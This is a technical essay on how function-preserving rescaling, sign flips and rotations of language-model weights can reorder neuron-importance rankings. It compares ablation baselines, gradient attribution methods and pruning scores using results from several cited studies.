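*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) works through the smallest case, a network with one input and one ReLU neuron. The network's function depends only on the products wv and wb and on the sign of w, so many different settings of w, v and b give the same function.

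For a ReLU neuron, c must be positive, because a negative c would make the neuron active on inputs where it was previously inactive.

A gated neuron has more freedom. Its activation is h = SiLU(g)·u, where the up-projection value u is a plain weighted sum of the inputs. We can multiply the up-projection weights by c, divide the output weights by c and leave the gate alone:

SiLU(g) · (cu) · (w/c) = SiLU(g) · u · w

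Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, derives this for positive c, but the same algebra holds for any nonzero c because u does not pass through a nonlinear function. Any up-projection bias must also be multiplied by c. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way because SiLU is nonlinear. SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(10) is almost exactly 10, not 7.3.

A negative c reverses the sign of h, which turns an AUROC of 0.95 for French into 0.05. A search for neurons with a high mean or a high AUROC on French would find the original neuron and miss the flipped one, although the two do exactly the same thing. Sorting by the distance of AUROC from 0.5 finds both. Interpreting a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most has the same problem, since a flip replaces those texts with the ones that activated it least. For a gated neuron, it is safer to read the texts with the highest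 activations and those with the lowest.

### Why a GELU neuron cannot be rescaled on its own

BERT and GPT-2 use ungated neurons with the activation function GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies the activation by 15.6 if the input starts at 0.1 (from 0.054 to 0.841), but by 11.9 if it starts at 1. Because the factor varies with the input, dividing the output weights by a single number cannot undo the change. Flipping the sign of the output weights cannot undo a sign flip in the input either, because GELU(−z) = GELU(z) − z. The rest of the network would have to supply the remaining linear term. A neuron with a GELU gate and a separate up-projection can still be rescaled through the up-projection.

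In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list the parameter changes that each activation function allows without altering the output of a network with one hidden layer. ReLU allows positive rescaling, and odd functions such as tanh allow sign flips. They also prove that all the function-preserving changes they study affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling neurons.

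Adding and duplicating neurons can also change a ranking, whatever the activation function. If a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights don't affect the model's outputs. Someone could therefore turn it into a perfect detector of French, and it would top a ranking by AUROC. A neuron that adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream could also be split into two copies that add 0.5 each, and both would then rank below a neuron that adds 0.6. These changes need an unused neuron or a wider layer, whereas every gated neuron can be rescaled.

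### Rotating the hidden state

Hidden-state dimensions have a different kind of freedom. Once we fold RMSNorm's learned gains into the weight matrices that follow, the layer only divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. A rotation Q doesn't change the length of a vector, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result:

RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q

To rotate a whole model, we apply the rotation Q to the token embeddings and to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. We apply the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, before every matrix that reads from the stream. Each block then computes what it did before, so the model's outputs stay the same. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so with LayerNorm only rotations that commute with that subtraction are allowed.

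Rescaling a single dimension doesn't work, because it changes the length of the vector and therefore every other normalised coordinate. Take a two-dimensional stream with the vector (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If we multiply the first coordinate by ten, the vector becomes (30, 4), which has length 30.3 and normalises to (0.99, 0.13). The second coordinate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.13 even though we didn't rescale it. The next matrix could compensate for both changes on this token, but their size varies from token to token, so a fixed matrix can't compensate on all of them.

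Normalisation almost cancels the effect of multiplying every dimension by the same number, and this scaling cannot reorder a ranking. The cancellation isn't exact because implementations add a small constant before taking the square root, so Kim leaves such near-symmetries out of the experiments.

Rotation can disrupt a ranking more than rescaling can, because it mixes dimensions. Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions, and plural and singular nouns differ by 1 in one of them and by 0 in the rest. A rotation can spread this difference evenly, so that each dimension has 1/64 of it, or about 0.016. A rotation can also gather a difference that was spread over thousands of dimensions into a single one. AUROC and mutual information stay the same when a neuron is rescaled by any positive number, but rotation can change them. It can also change the effect of zeroing "dimension 5", which is a different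 direction in the rotated model. Even a massive activation can be spread out until it no longer stands out. The value of −1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, spread evenly over that model's 5,120 dimensions, would have a magnitude of about 18 in each.

A ranking of hidden-state dimensions therefore assumes that training has made the individual coordinates special. There is some reason to think so, because Adam keeps separate statistics for each weight and a model trained without Adam avoided the usual outliers. But the assumption still needs evidence from inside the trained model, because it can't be tested from the function the model computes alone.

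MLP neurons don't have this problem. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons would change what the block computes. Rotating the residual stream leaves the neurons' activations and the lengths of their output weights unchanged.

Rows of attention matrices can be rewritten even more freely than hidden-state dimensions. This matters for studies such as that of Eswar and colleagues, who rank these rows alongside MLP rows. Within one attention head, any invertible matrix can mix the rows of the value matrix, provided the output matrix undoes the mixing. Kim proves that deleting one coordinate of such a product can change it by any amount above a fixed minimum, depending on how the product is written. The importance of a single value row therefore depends on which of many equivalent ways of writing the weights the model uses, even if a researcher measures it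 by ablation.

### Which scores change when c is 10

Suppose we multiply one gated neuron's up-projection weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. The values in the table are made up but consistent. They are for a single token, except the variance, which is calculated over a whole dataset. Each gradient is the rate at which the model's loss (its prediction error) changes with the named quantity.

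| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size, \|h\| | 0.4 | 4 |
| Variance of h | 0.25 | 25 |
| Length of the up-projection weights | 1.2 | 12 |
| Length of the output weights, ‖w‖ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gradient for the up-projection weights | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Gradient for the output weights | 0.5 | 5 |
| Gradient for the activation | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Activation × its gradient | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| \|h\| · ‖w‖ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
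| Var(h) · ‖w‖² | 1 | 1 |

The gradients change because raising the new activation by 1 has the same effect as raising the old one by 0.1, so the new gradient is a tenth as large. Multiplying an activation by its gradient cancels this factor, as does multiplying a weight by its own gradient. Pruning scores known as Taylor scores are based on such products. A score that averages squared gradients without multiplying them by the weights, such as a diagonal Fisher score, changes by a factor of 100.

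Two of the baselines in *NEAT*, activation size and output-weight length, therefore depend on c, but their product does not. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* uses a signed version of the product:

importance = ‖mean(h) · w‖

It then divides each score by the total for the layer. Multiplying h by c and dividing w by c leaves every score unchanged, so the total is unchanged too. This also holds for negative c, because a vector and its opposite have the same length.

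### Variance weighted by the output norm

The last score in the table measures the error from replacing a neuron's activation with a constant. If we fix the activation h at its mean μ, the block's output on a given token is off by (h − μ)·w. The average squared length of this error is Var(h)·‖w‖². Variance alone measures how much the activation varies, and multiplying by ‖w‖² converts that into how much the output varies.

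Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, compares the two scores as ways to choose which neurons to remove. Proposition 2 of the paper states that if a ReLU neuron's activation is multiplied by s and its output weights are divided by s, then

Var(sh) · ‖w/s‖² = Var(h) · ‖w‖²

while the variance alone is multiplied by s². If each neuron can have its own s, then any order of the neurons with non-zero variance is possible in a ranking by variance. The algebra also covers rescaling the up-projection of a gated neuron, where s may be negative.

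Asiaee rescaled each unit in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, which changed the classifiers' output scores by less than 0.00001. Asiaee then selected the top half of the units before and after rescaling. In a network with 256 such units, the weighted score selected the same half every time. Selecting by variance alone gave two halves with a Jaccard index of 0.346, which means they shared about 51% of their units, compared with 50% for two random halves. Factors between 0.1 and 10 were nearly as disruptive, with a Jaccard index of 0.371. A second network with 64 units gave similar results.

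The choice of units also affected how well the smaller network imitated the original. Asiaee swapped some internal activations between inputs and checked how often the two networks still predicted the same class. After the strongest rescaling, the network chosen by the weighted score agreed with the original 13.1 percentage points more often than the one chosen by variance. Without rescaling, the advantage was only about one point (67.5% to 66.6% when keeping half the units) and was not statistically significant. In these two classifiers, variance ranked units reasonably well at the scale that training had left. The rescaling tests used only vision models, so they do not show whether the same is true of language models.

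### Any gradient ranking is possible

Raw gradients behave like variance, but with two parts that move in opposite directions. Kim considers a component with two sets of weights, such as a neuron's up-projection and output weights, and combines the lengths of their gradients into one score S. If a and b are the squared lengths before rescaling, then multiplying one set of weights by c and dividing the other by c gives

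S² = ac² + b/c²

The c² goes to one set or the other, depending on which one we multiply. Rescaling can lower S² only to 2√(ab), but it can raise the score without limit. Suppose neuron P has a = b = 9 and neuron Q has a = b = 1. Their scores are 4.2 and 1.4, so P ranks first. Rescaling Q with c = 5 raises its score to √(25 + 0.04), or about 5.0, and Q then ranks first.

Kim's theorem extends this to any number of components. One can choose a target above every component's minimum score, then rescale each component to score slightly above the target, in any order wanted. Every ranking is therefore possible without changing the function. The theorem requires that each component can be rescaled independently and that neither of its gradients is zero. Gated MLP neurons and standard attention heads meet the first condition. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention block. It compares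 tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c leaves the product unchanged. Kim reversed the order of all 12 heads in a layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using factors from 0.159 to 4.53, and none of the model's predictions changed.

In the main experiments, which also concern attention heads, Kim rescaled the heads in individual layers of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models by factors from 0.125 to 10 and compared the top three heads by raw gradient before and after. The median overlap across 66 such audits was one head out of three. Two random choices of three heads from 12 share 0.75 heads on average, so in a typical audit the two lists overlapped little more than they would by chance. Three other measures gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 audits: the effect of ablating each head,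 the product of weight length and gradient length, and the raw gradient after balancing, which means rescaling each pair of matrices to equal lengths.

Among the text classifiers, rescaling had the largest effect on ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, in a test of whether film reviews are positive. The full model was 95.18% accurate. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients out of 144, once using the original weights and once using rescaled ones. The two lists shared 18 heads, but one pruned model was 50.92% accurate, close to guessing, and the other was 94.84% accurate.

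The bad list came from the original weights and removed every head in the final layer, whereas the list from the rescaled weights kept two of them. Rescaling happened to improve a bad ranking here. Balancing the weights first makes the two lists identical, but Kim points out that the shared list can still be harmful.

These factors were deliberately large. In a separate set of 324 audits on DistilBERT, factors from 0.125 to 10 gave a mean top-three overlap of 0.512, while factors from 0.5 to 2 gave 0.787. Yet when Kim applied the smaller range to a RoBERTa model trained to recognise paraphrases, pruning from the two rankings gave accuracies 17.89 points apart. On the film-review task, the same range also changed which heads were pruned from RoBERTa, but the accuracies differed by less than a point.

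Kim's paper has one experiment on MLP neurons, covering three layers of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 5,632 gated neurons per layer. After rescaling by factors from 0.125 to 10, the top 128 neurons by raw gradient had a median overlap of 35.2% with the original top 128. Nearly two-thirds of the top neurons therefore changed, though two random lists would share only 2.3%. Balancing raised the median overlap to 100%. Kim reports no pruning results for these neurons, so it is unclear how much the change in ranking would affect a pruned model's performance.

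### Do real models come with arbitrary scales?

Some software rescales models in these ways. Quantisation tools store weights with fewer digits, and Kim cites one that evens out the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers and another that moves scale from activations into the matching weights. A different compression method rotates the hidden state before deleting rows and columns. Ranking neurons by a scale-dependent score may therefore give a different list for the processed model than for the original, even if the loss of digits has no effect.

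Ordinary checkpoints are much less extreme. Kim measured the attention heads of eight public text and vision models and found that the factors needed to balance each pair of matrices were all between 0.837 and 1.077. Balancing therefore changes the relative scale of two heads by a factor of at most 1.077/0.837, or about 1.29. This could swap two heads ranked by a score proportional to c only if their scores were within 29% of each other. For a variance, which is proportional to c², they would have to be within about 66%. Even Kim's mildest audits allowed a fourfold relative change. The experiments show that raw gradients are not determined by the model's function alone, but they exaggerate how much a ranking of heads would change if a researcher balanced an untouched checkpoint.

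The eight measurements do not cover MLP neurons, which might be less balanced. In a model the size of BERT, a head's value matrix has 768 × 64 weights, so differences between individual coordinates tend to average out. An MLP neuron has only one vector of input weights and one of output weights. The ratio of these two vectors' lengths shows how balanced the neuron is, and it can be computed from the weights without running the model.

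### How training sets the scale

There is a reason to expect rough balance in a gated neuron. The gradient of the loss satisfies

w_up · ∇w_up = h · (gradient for h) = w_out · ∇w_out

where w_up and w_out are the up-projection and output weights and ∇ marks the gradient for each. In the table above, all three would be 0.12. (If the up-projection has a bias, w_up includes it.) Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the squared lengths of the two weight vectors therefore change at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant. Kim cites a 2018 proof of this by Du and colleagues, which covers a wider class of networks.

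A neuron's initial imbalance therefore persists, but it matters less as the weights grow. If the squared lengths start at 4 and 1, the first vector is twice as long as the second. If training adds 10 to each, they become 14 and 11, and the first is only 1.13 times as long. Many models also start close to balance. Both vectors have as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, so if all the weights come from the same random distribution, the two vectors will have nearly equal lengths.

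Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the remaining imbalance. It acts like a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which after rescaling is

c²‖w_up‖² + ‖w_out‖²/c²

This is smallest when the two vectors have the same length, at c = √(‖w_out‖/‖w_up‖), which is also Kim's formula for balancing. Under gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step would remove about 0.006% of the difference in squared lengths, and about 0.25% of the original difference would remain after 100,000 steps.

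Language models usually train with AdamW, which combines weight decay with a separate step size for each weight. The identity above still holds, but the steps no longer follow the gradient. The difference is therefore not exactly conserved, and these rates are only a rough guide. Kim tracked the balance of attention heads while fine-tuning DistilBERT with AdamW for three epochs. The summary figures stayed the same to three decimal places, so in this case fine-tuning kept the scales set by pretraining.

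The scale also affects what a model learns next. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that gradient descent takes different paths from two versions of the same function, and that starting from badly unbalanced weights can produce arbitrarily poor results. By choosing the scale carefully before training, they reached the usual accuracy on an image-recognition task in 1.5 times fewer epochs. Kim found a similar dependence with AdamW. After one RoBERTa layer was rescaled, a single update changed the product of its value and output matrices 3.5 times as much as it would have without the rescaling, and in a noticeably different direction. A neuron's scale therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so two training procedures could produce the same function with different rankings.

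Weight decay penalises some equivalent versions of a model equally. Flipping the sign of a gated neuron doesn't change the length of its weights, so its sign remains arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream also preserves the sum of squared weights, so weight decay doesn't favour the model's final coordinates over rotated ones.

Balancing makes a ranking by activation size repeatable, apart from the sign, but it is only one of several possible conventions. Suppose neuron A's input and output weights both have length 1 and its average |h| is 1, while neuron B's weights both have length 2 and its average |h| is 0.8. For a gated neuron, "input weights" here means the up-projection. Each convention in the table rescales both neurons without changing the function:

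| Convention | Average \|h\| for A | Average \|h\| for B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights have length 1 | 1 | 0.4 | A |
| Input and output weights have equal length | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Output weights have length 1 | 1 | 1.6 | B |

Theiss and colleagues argue for the smallest possible weights, which in this example means input and output weights of equal length. They find that in networks with one hidden layer, this choice restores a unique geometry in which features count according to their contribution to the function. But a balanced neuron's activation grows with the square root of ‖w_in‖·‖w_out‖, where w_in is its input weights, while the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream grows with the product itself. B therefore ranks second after balancing even though it adds more than A. The third convention is the right one for ranking MLP neurons by how much each adds to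 the residual stream, and it gives the same order as |h|·‖w_out‖ computed on the original weights.

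## Do ablation and attribution settle which neurons matter?

Balancing a model's weights gives every neuron a definite scale. Another solution is to use a score that doesn't depend on scale, such as the one ablation gives. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value and measures how much the model's output changes. Rescaling a gated neuron doesn't change the vector it adds to the residual stream, so setting its activation to zero changes the output by the same amount before and after rescaling. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate this change without running the model again for each neuron. Both methods still require a baseline, the value that replaces the activation, and the choice of baseline can also reorder a ranking.

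### Choosing a baseline

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Resampled ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, which may be a random text or a close match, such as the same sentence with a singular noun in place of a plural. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its mean and its resampled values by the same factor and leaves zero at zero, so none of the three methods depends on the neuron's units, whereas replacing the activation with a fixed nonzero value such as 1 would.

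For an MLP neuron with activation h and output weights w, a baseline b changes the block's output by (b − h)·w. The average squared length of this change over a dataset is

(Var(h) + (μ − b)²) · ‖w‖²

where μ is the neuron's mean. Under mean ablation the second term disappears, which leaves the weighted variance that Asiaee tested, and under zero ablation it becomes μ². Resampling from random tokens in the same dataset gives 2·Var(h)·‖w‖², because the replacement varies as much as the original. The table shows the results for three neurons whose output weights have length 1:

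| Neuron | Activation | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | always 8 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | −1 or 1, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 7 or 9, equally often | 65 | 1 | 2 |

Zero-ablating neuron X changes the block's output a great deal, while mean-ablating it doesn't change the output at all. The effect on the model's predictions also depends on later layers, but if X's activation never changes, mean ablation cannot affect the predictions.

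Zero ablation also depends on how the model's weights are written. Suppose the feed-forward block has an output bias, a vector it adds on every token. Since X adds 8·w on every token, we could add 8·w to the bias and delete X without changing what the model computes. Zero ablation rates X as important in the original model, but the rewritten model has no X. Mean ablation gives X no importance even in the original model.

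Zero ablation is still the right test for some purposes, such as finding out how much damage deleting neurons would do if the rest of the model were not adjusted. Setting the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their average did no harm, much as with X. A claim that a neuron tracks plural nouns, however, is about how its activation varies, and mean ablation or resampling tests this more directly.

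Mean ablation requires a choice of dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every French token and 0 on every English one. If a researcher computes the mean over French text alone, the mean is 5, so ablation has no effect on French and the neuron looks useless. If the researcher uses an equal mix of the two languages, the mean is 2.5 and ablation changes the activation on every token.

### How much the baseline matters in practice

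Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared baselines in three language models and one image model. Their neurons are coordinates of an attention head's output just before the output matrix, so they are neither MLP neurons nor hidden-state dimensions. The researchers removed randomly chosen neurons, 10% at a time, and repeated this with three random seeds. They also proposed peak ablation, which replaces an activation with the neuron's most common value. The table shows the prediction loss after removing half the neurons (lower is better):

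| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 | 3.75 |
| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 | 5.19 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 | 5.33 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 4.89 | 4.71 | 7.85 |

Peak ablation did the least damage here, but only slightly less than mean and zero ablation. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons removed, the order reversed, and resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss, at 11.32, compared with 13.53 for peak ablation.

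The peak, mean and zero baselines give similar results because they are nearly equal for most of these neurons, whose activations are spread fairly evenly around zero. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because the activation function skews their activations towards positive values, which makes them harder to analyse. The choice of baseline may therefore matter more for MLP neurons. For example, a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its mean is above zero unless the activation is always zero.

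Resampling did much more damage, partly because replacing a value with a random one produces twice the average squared error of replacing it with the mean. The replacement values also came from meaningless strings of tokens, which is a harsher test than taking them from a matched sentence.

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablating a neuron harms a model in two ways. It removes the information the neuron carried, and it puts the model in a state unlike any it encountered in training. A ranking of neurons should reflect the lost information, but the measured harm also includes the second effect, whose size depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the neuron's activation.

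Because the researchers chose neurons at random, the experiment measures average damage, not changes in a ranking. The averages could be close even if the choice of baseline reorders the top of the list. A few neurons with means far from zero would be enough to cause this reordering, and the researchers did find a minority of such neurons.

Peak ablation can also reintroduce a dependence on the scale of a neuron's activations. It replaces each activation with the neuron's most common value, which it estimates by sorting activations into bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. If the bins have the same width for every neuron, all the activations of a low-variance neuron may fall into a single bin, and the replacement value then depends on where the bin's edges lie.

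### Estimating an ablation from gradients

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately on a single text takes 458,752 runs of the model. Gradients provide estimates for all of them from one forward and one backward pass. If L is the loss, replacing activation h with b changes it by about

(b − h) · ∂L/∂h

With b = 0, this is −h · ∂L/∂h, so activation × gradient is a first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. The estimate assumes the loss is linear between the current activation and zero. As explained earlier, rescaling a neuron does not change activation × gradient.

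The corresponding estimate for mean ablation uses (h − μ) × gradient. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4, a mean of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.3. Zero ablation should then lower the loss by about 0.12, which makes the neuron appear harmful, while mean ablation should raise it by about 0.03, which makes the neuron appear slightly helpful.

The straight-line assumption fails when the output no longer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose the activation h is 3 and the output is min(h, 1). The gradient is zero, so activation × gradient gives the neuron a score of zero, but setting h to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation, then multiplying by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so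 the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. With a baseline of 2, the score is 0, which is also correct because replacing 3 with 2 doesn't change the output.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, applied the method to neurons inside a network. They start from a reference input, such as an all-black image, and change it in small steps into the real input. The score for a neuron is

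Σ (gradient for the neuron × change in its activation)

summed over the steps. They proved that this is equivalent to an existing measure called conductance but is easier to compute. Rescaling a neuron leaves this score unchanged, as it does activation × gradient. Adding a constant to the activations, with later weights adjusted to compensate, does not affect it either. A neuron that stays at 8 along the whole path scores zero.

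The baseline is now an entire input instead of one number per neuron. A black image is a fairly natural baseline, but text has no obvious equivalent. An empty prompt, a row of padding tokens and a set of zero vectors are all possible, and they can give different scores.

In the networks that Shrikumar and colleagues considered, the scores in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the real input and its output for the reference. The scores add up this way only if everything the network computes passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past the MLP neurons, so the scores of one layer's MLP neurons account for only part of the difference.

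Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each image, they selected the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the reference, then set those neurons to their reference values. They compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference. They warn that the two methods may not match so closely elsewhere, because a single gradient can fail when the output stops responding. They selected neurons by the raw difference in activation, so the test favoured neurons with large activations.

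A third method, DeepLIFT, had a much lower error of 145.7. But its rules use the network's internal structure, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Methods can also disagree about how to divide importance within a group of neurons. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 and the baseline is zero. In the first row of the table, the output requires both neurons, while in the second, either one is enough. The middle three columns give the score of one neuron.

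| Output | Zero ablation | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop when both are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ · h₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When either of two neurons can produce the full output alone, ablating them one at a time makes both look useless, although ablating both lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients gives each neuron half the credit but does not show whether the model needs one of them or both. This disagreement does not depend on units of measurement, so no normalisation can remove it.

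*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that six MLP neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B help the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers set all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except four that are important on many kinds of text. They then removed every possible combination of the six and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

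With all six neurons in place, the average divergence was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Keeping only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, prevented most of this increase, giving a divergence of 0.68. Yet removing only that neuron had almost no effect, because the other five could replace it.

A ranking by single-neuron ablation in this setting would place all six near the bottom. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

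### Which rankings find neurons that the model uses?

Antverg and Belinkov provide evidence that raw units may be useful for finding neurons the model uses. They compared their three rankings of hidden-state dimensions in 156 configurations of multilingual BERT (52 combinations of language and grammatical attribute in each of three layers). They repeated the work on XLM-R, a multilingual model based on RoBERTa.

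Earlier studies usually trained a probe, used it to rank neurons, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top neurons. This confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing both a linear and a Gaussian probe with each of seven rankings: the lists from three ranking methods, those lists reversed, and a random order.

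In almost half of the configurations, every proper list did better than the random order and every reversed list did worse, as expected. In the rest, one probe was so much better than the other that the ranking hardly mattered. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with a random or reversed list than the linear probe did with its own best list. In other configurations, the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe had the same advantage.

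Some of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorisation. The researchers gave each word a random label and tested whether the probes could learn those labels. For all but small sets of neurons, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels was smaller for the Gaussian probe than for the linear probe, whichever ranking the Gaussian probe used.

To compare rankings fairly, a researcher should keep the probe fixed and change only the ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov did this with small numbers of neurons, the linear probe often did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. Z-scoring can improve a probe's training, so a researcher should also compare raw and z-scored rankings using the same probe on the same version of the activations.

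Zero ablation did not help to separate the rankings. In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the model's error rate. In some cases, a reversed list even gave better results than the original. Antverg and Belinkov therefore relied on shifting the top k dimensions, as described earlier, using this formula:

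new activation = h + α · (mean for the new value − mean for the current value)

The multiplier α fell from 8 for the highest-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest.

The researchers tested number, tense and gender in Spanish and French, and number and tense in English, across three layers, for a total of 24 cases. In multilingual BERT, Probeless, which ranks neurons by raw difference in means, produced the most intended changes (the same word with the attribute changed) in 19 cases. The linear ranking was best in the other five, and the Gaussian ranking was best in none. Probeless had a smaller lead in XLM-R, where it was best in 11 cases, the linear ranking was best in eight, and the two tied in five.

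These results suggest that raw differences in means may carry information about which dimensions the model uses, and that z-scoring would remove it. This is plausible for hidden-state dimensions because one dimension can't be rescaled freely without changing the model. If one dimension changes by 2 between singular and plural and another changes by 0.6, the first alters the vector that later layers receive by a larger amount, even if the second is a better sign of the plural.

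But the intervention itself uses raw differences in means, so this was not a controlled test of scale. For an attribute with two values, Probeless selects the dimensions with the largest differences and gives larger multipliers to those with larger differences, so no other list of k dimensions can move the vector further. Probeless might therefore do better simply because its interventions are stronger.

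Neurons A and B from the earlier example have differences in means of 2 and 0.6, and standard deviations of 4 and 0.2. If we shift only the top neuron, by 8 times its difference in means, a raw ranking selects A and moves it by 16, while a standardised ranking selects B and moves it by 4.8. The larger move could change more predictions even if B affects the model more per unit of activation.

The three rankings differ in how they select dimensions as well as in their units. The linear ranking depends on how its penalties divide weight between correlated dimensions, and the Gaussian ranking avoids dimensions that repeat information. A controlled test would rank the same dimensions by difference in means before and after z-scoring, then move the dimensions selected by each ranking by the same total distance.

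### Seven ways to choose what to remove

Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores by zeroing the weight-matrix rows that ranked least important on each one. For each score, they ranked all 1,376,256 rows in Llama 3.1 8B in one list. A gated MLP neuron has two rows of its own, one for the gate and one for the up-projection, and setting either to zero switches the neuron off. Gate and up-projection rows make up two-thirds of the total. The rest belong to attention matrices or to the down-projection, whose rows each write to one hidden-state dimension.

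Three of the scores measure size. The first is the average size of the weights in a row, and the second, mean activation, is the average size of the row's output. The third, a version of the pruning method Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results. Two more scores come from attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network and divides the credit at each step, and integrated gradients averages gradients over 16 steps from a baseline of zero. The remaining two are a random order and a consensus of the two attribution rankings. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with average accuracy on eight language tasks in the last column.

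| Score | Perplexity, 10% removed | Perplexity, 30% removed | Accuracy, 30% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 67.1 |
| Random order | 40,100 | 762,286 | 31.6 |
| Weight size | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 | 30.8 |
| Wanda | 20,028 | 360,083 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 | 29.9 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 97.8 | 38.3 |
| Consensus | 16.2 | 66.1 | 39.2 |

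Integrated gradients did far better than any measure of size, although removing 30% of the rows still damaged the model severely. In the other four models, removing 30% by attribution also left perplexity lower than removing 30% by size-based scores. But in Gemma 3 12B, removing the lowest 10% of rows by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. The best score can therefore depend on the model and on how many rows are removed.

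Perplexity can also exaggerate practical differences between badly damaged models. The LRP order gave almost a thousand times lower perplexity than a random order, but slightly lower accuracy on the eight tasks.

Much of the advantage of attribution came from how many rows it removed from each layer. Eswar and colleagues kept each method's layer counts but chose the rows within each layer at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301, against 762,286 for a fully random order. On a logarithmic scale, the layer counts account for about 70% of integrated gradients' improvement over random removal. With LRP's layer counts, random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from the rows LRP had chosen.

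This matters for normalisation because activation sizes differ greatly between layers, and a single list compares rows from all of them. Weight size and Wanda tended to give higher scores to late layers, whereas the attribution methods gave higher scores to early and middle ones. The two groups of rankings were negatively correlated, with Spearman correlations between −0.30 and −0.58. Ranking rows separately within each layer might improve the size-based scores, but the language-modelling tests did not include this.

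Mean activation can also overrate gate rows. If a gate value stays near −6, its average size is large, but SiLU(−6) is only about −0.015, so the neuron is almost off and setting the gate to zero changes very little. Pruning by this score would keep the row even though it barely affects the model's output.

Z-scoring would not solve the problem, because the ranking would then depend mostly on the shape of each row's distribution. Every standardised row has a variance of 1, and if its values are normally distributed, their average absolute value is about 0.8. A score that identifies which rows matter must include some information about what happens after the activation, which gradients provide.

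The audit also measured damage by setting rows to zero, and its version of integrated gradients used a zero baseline. A test with mean ablation could have given a different order.

### Comparing raw and standardised scores

Shilov and colleagues made the closest recent comparison of raw and standardised scores for MLP neurons. Their method looks for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together on many prompts. For each prompt, it scores every MLP neuron at the last token and keeps the top five in each layer. The main score is

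|h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The method then links neurons that appear together unusually often and divides the resulting network into groups.

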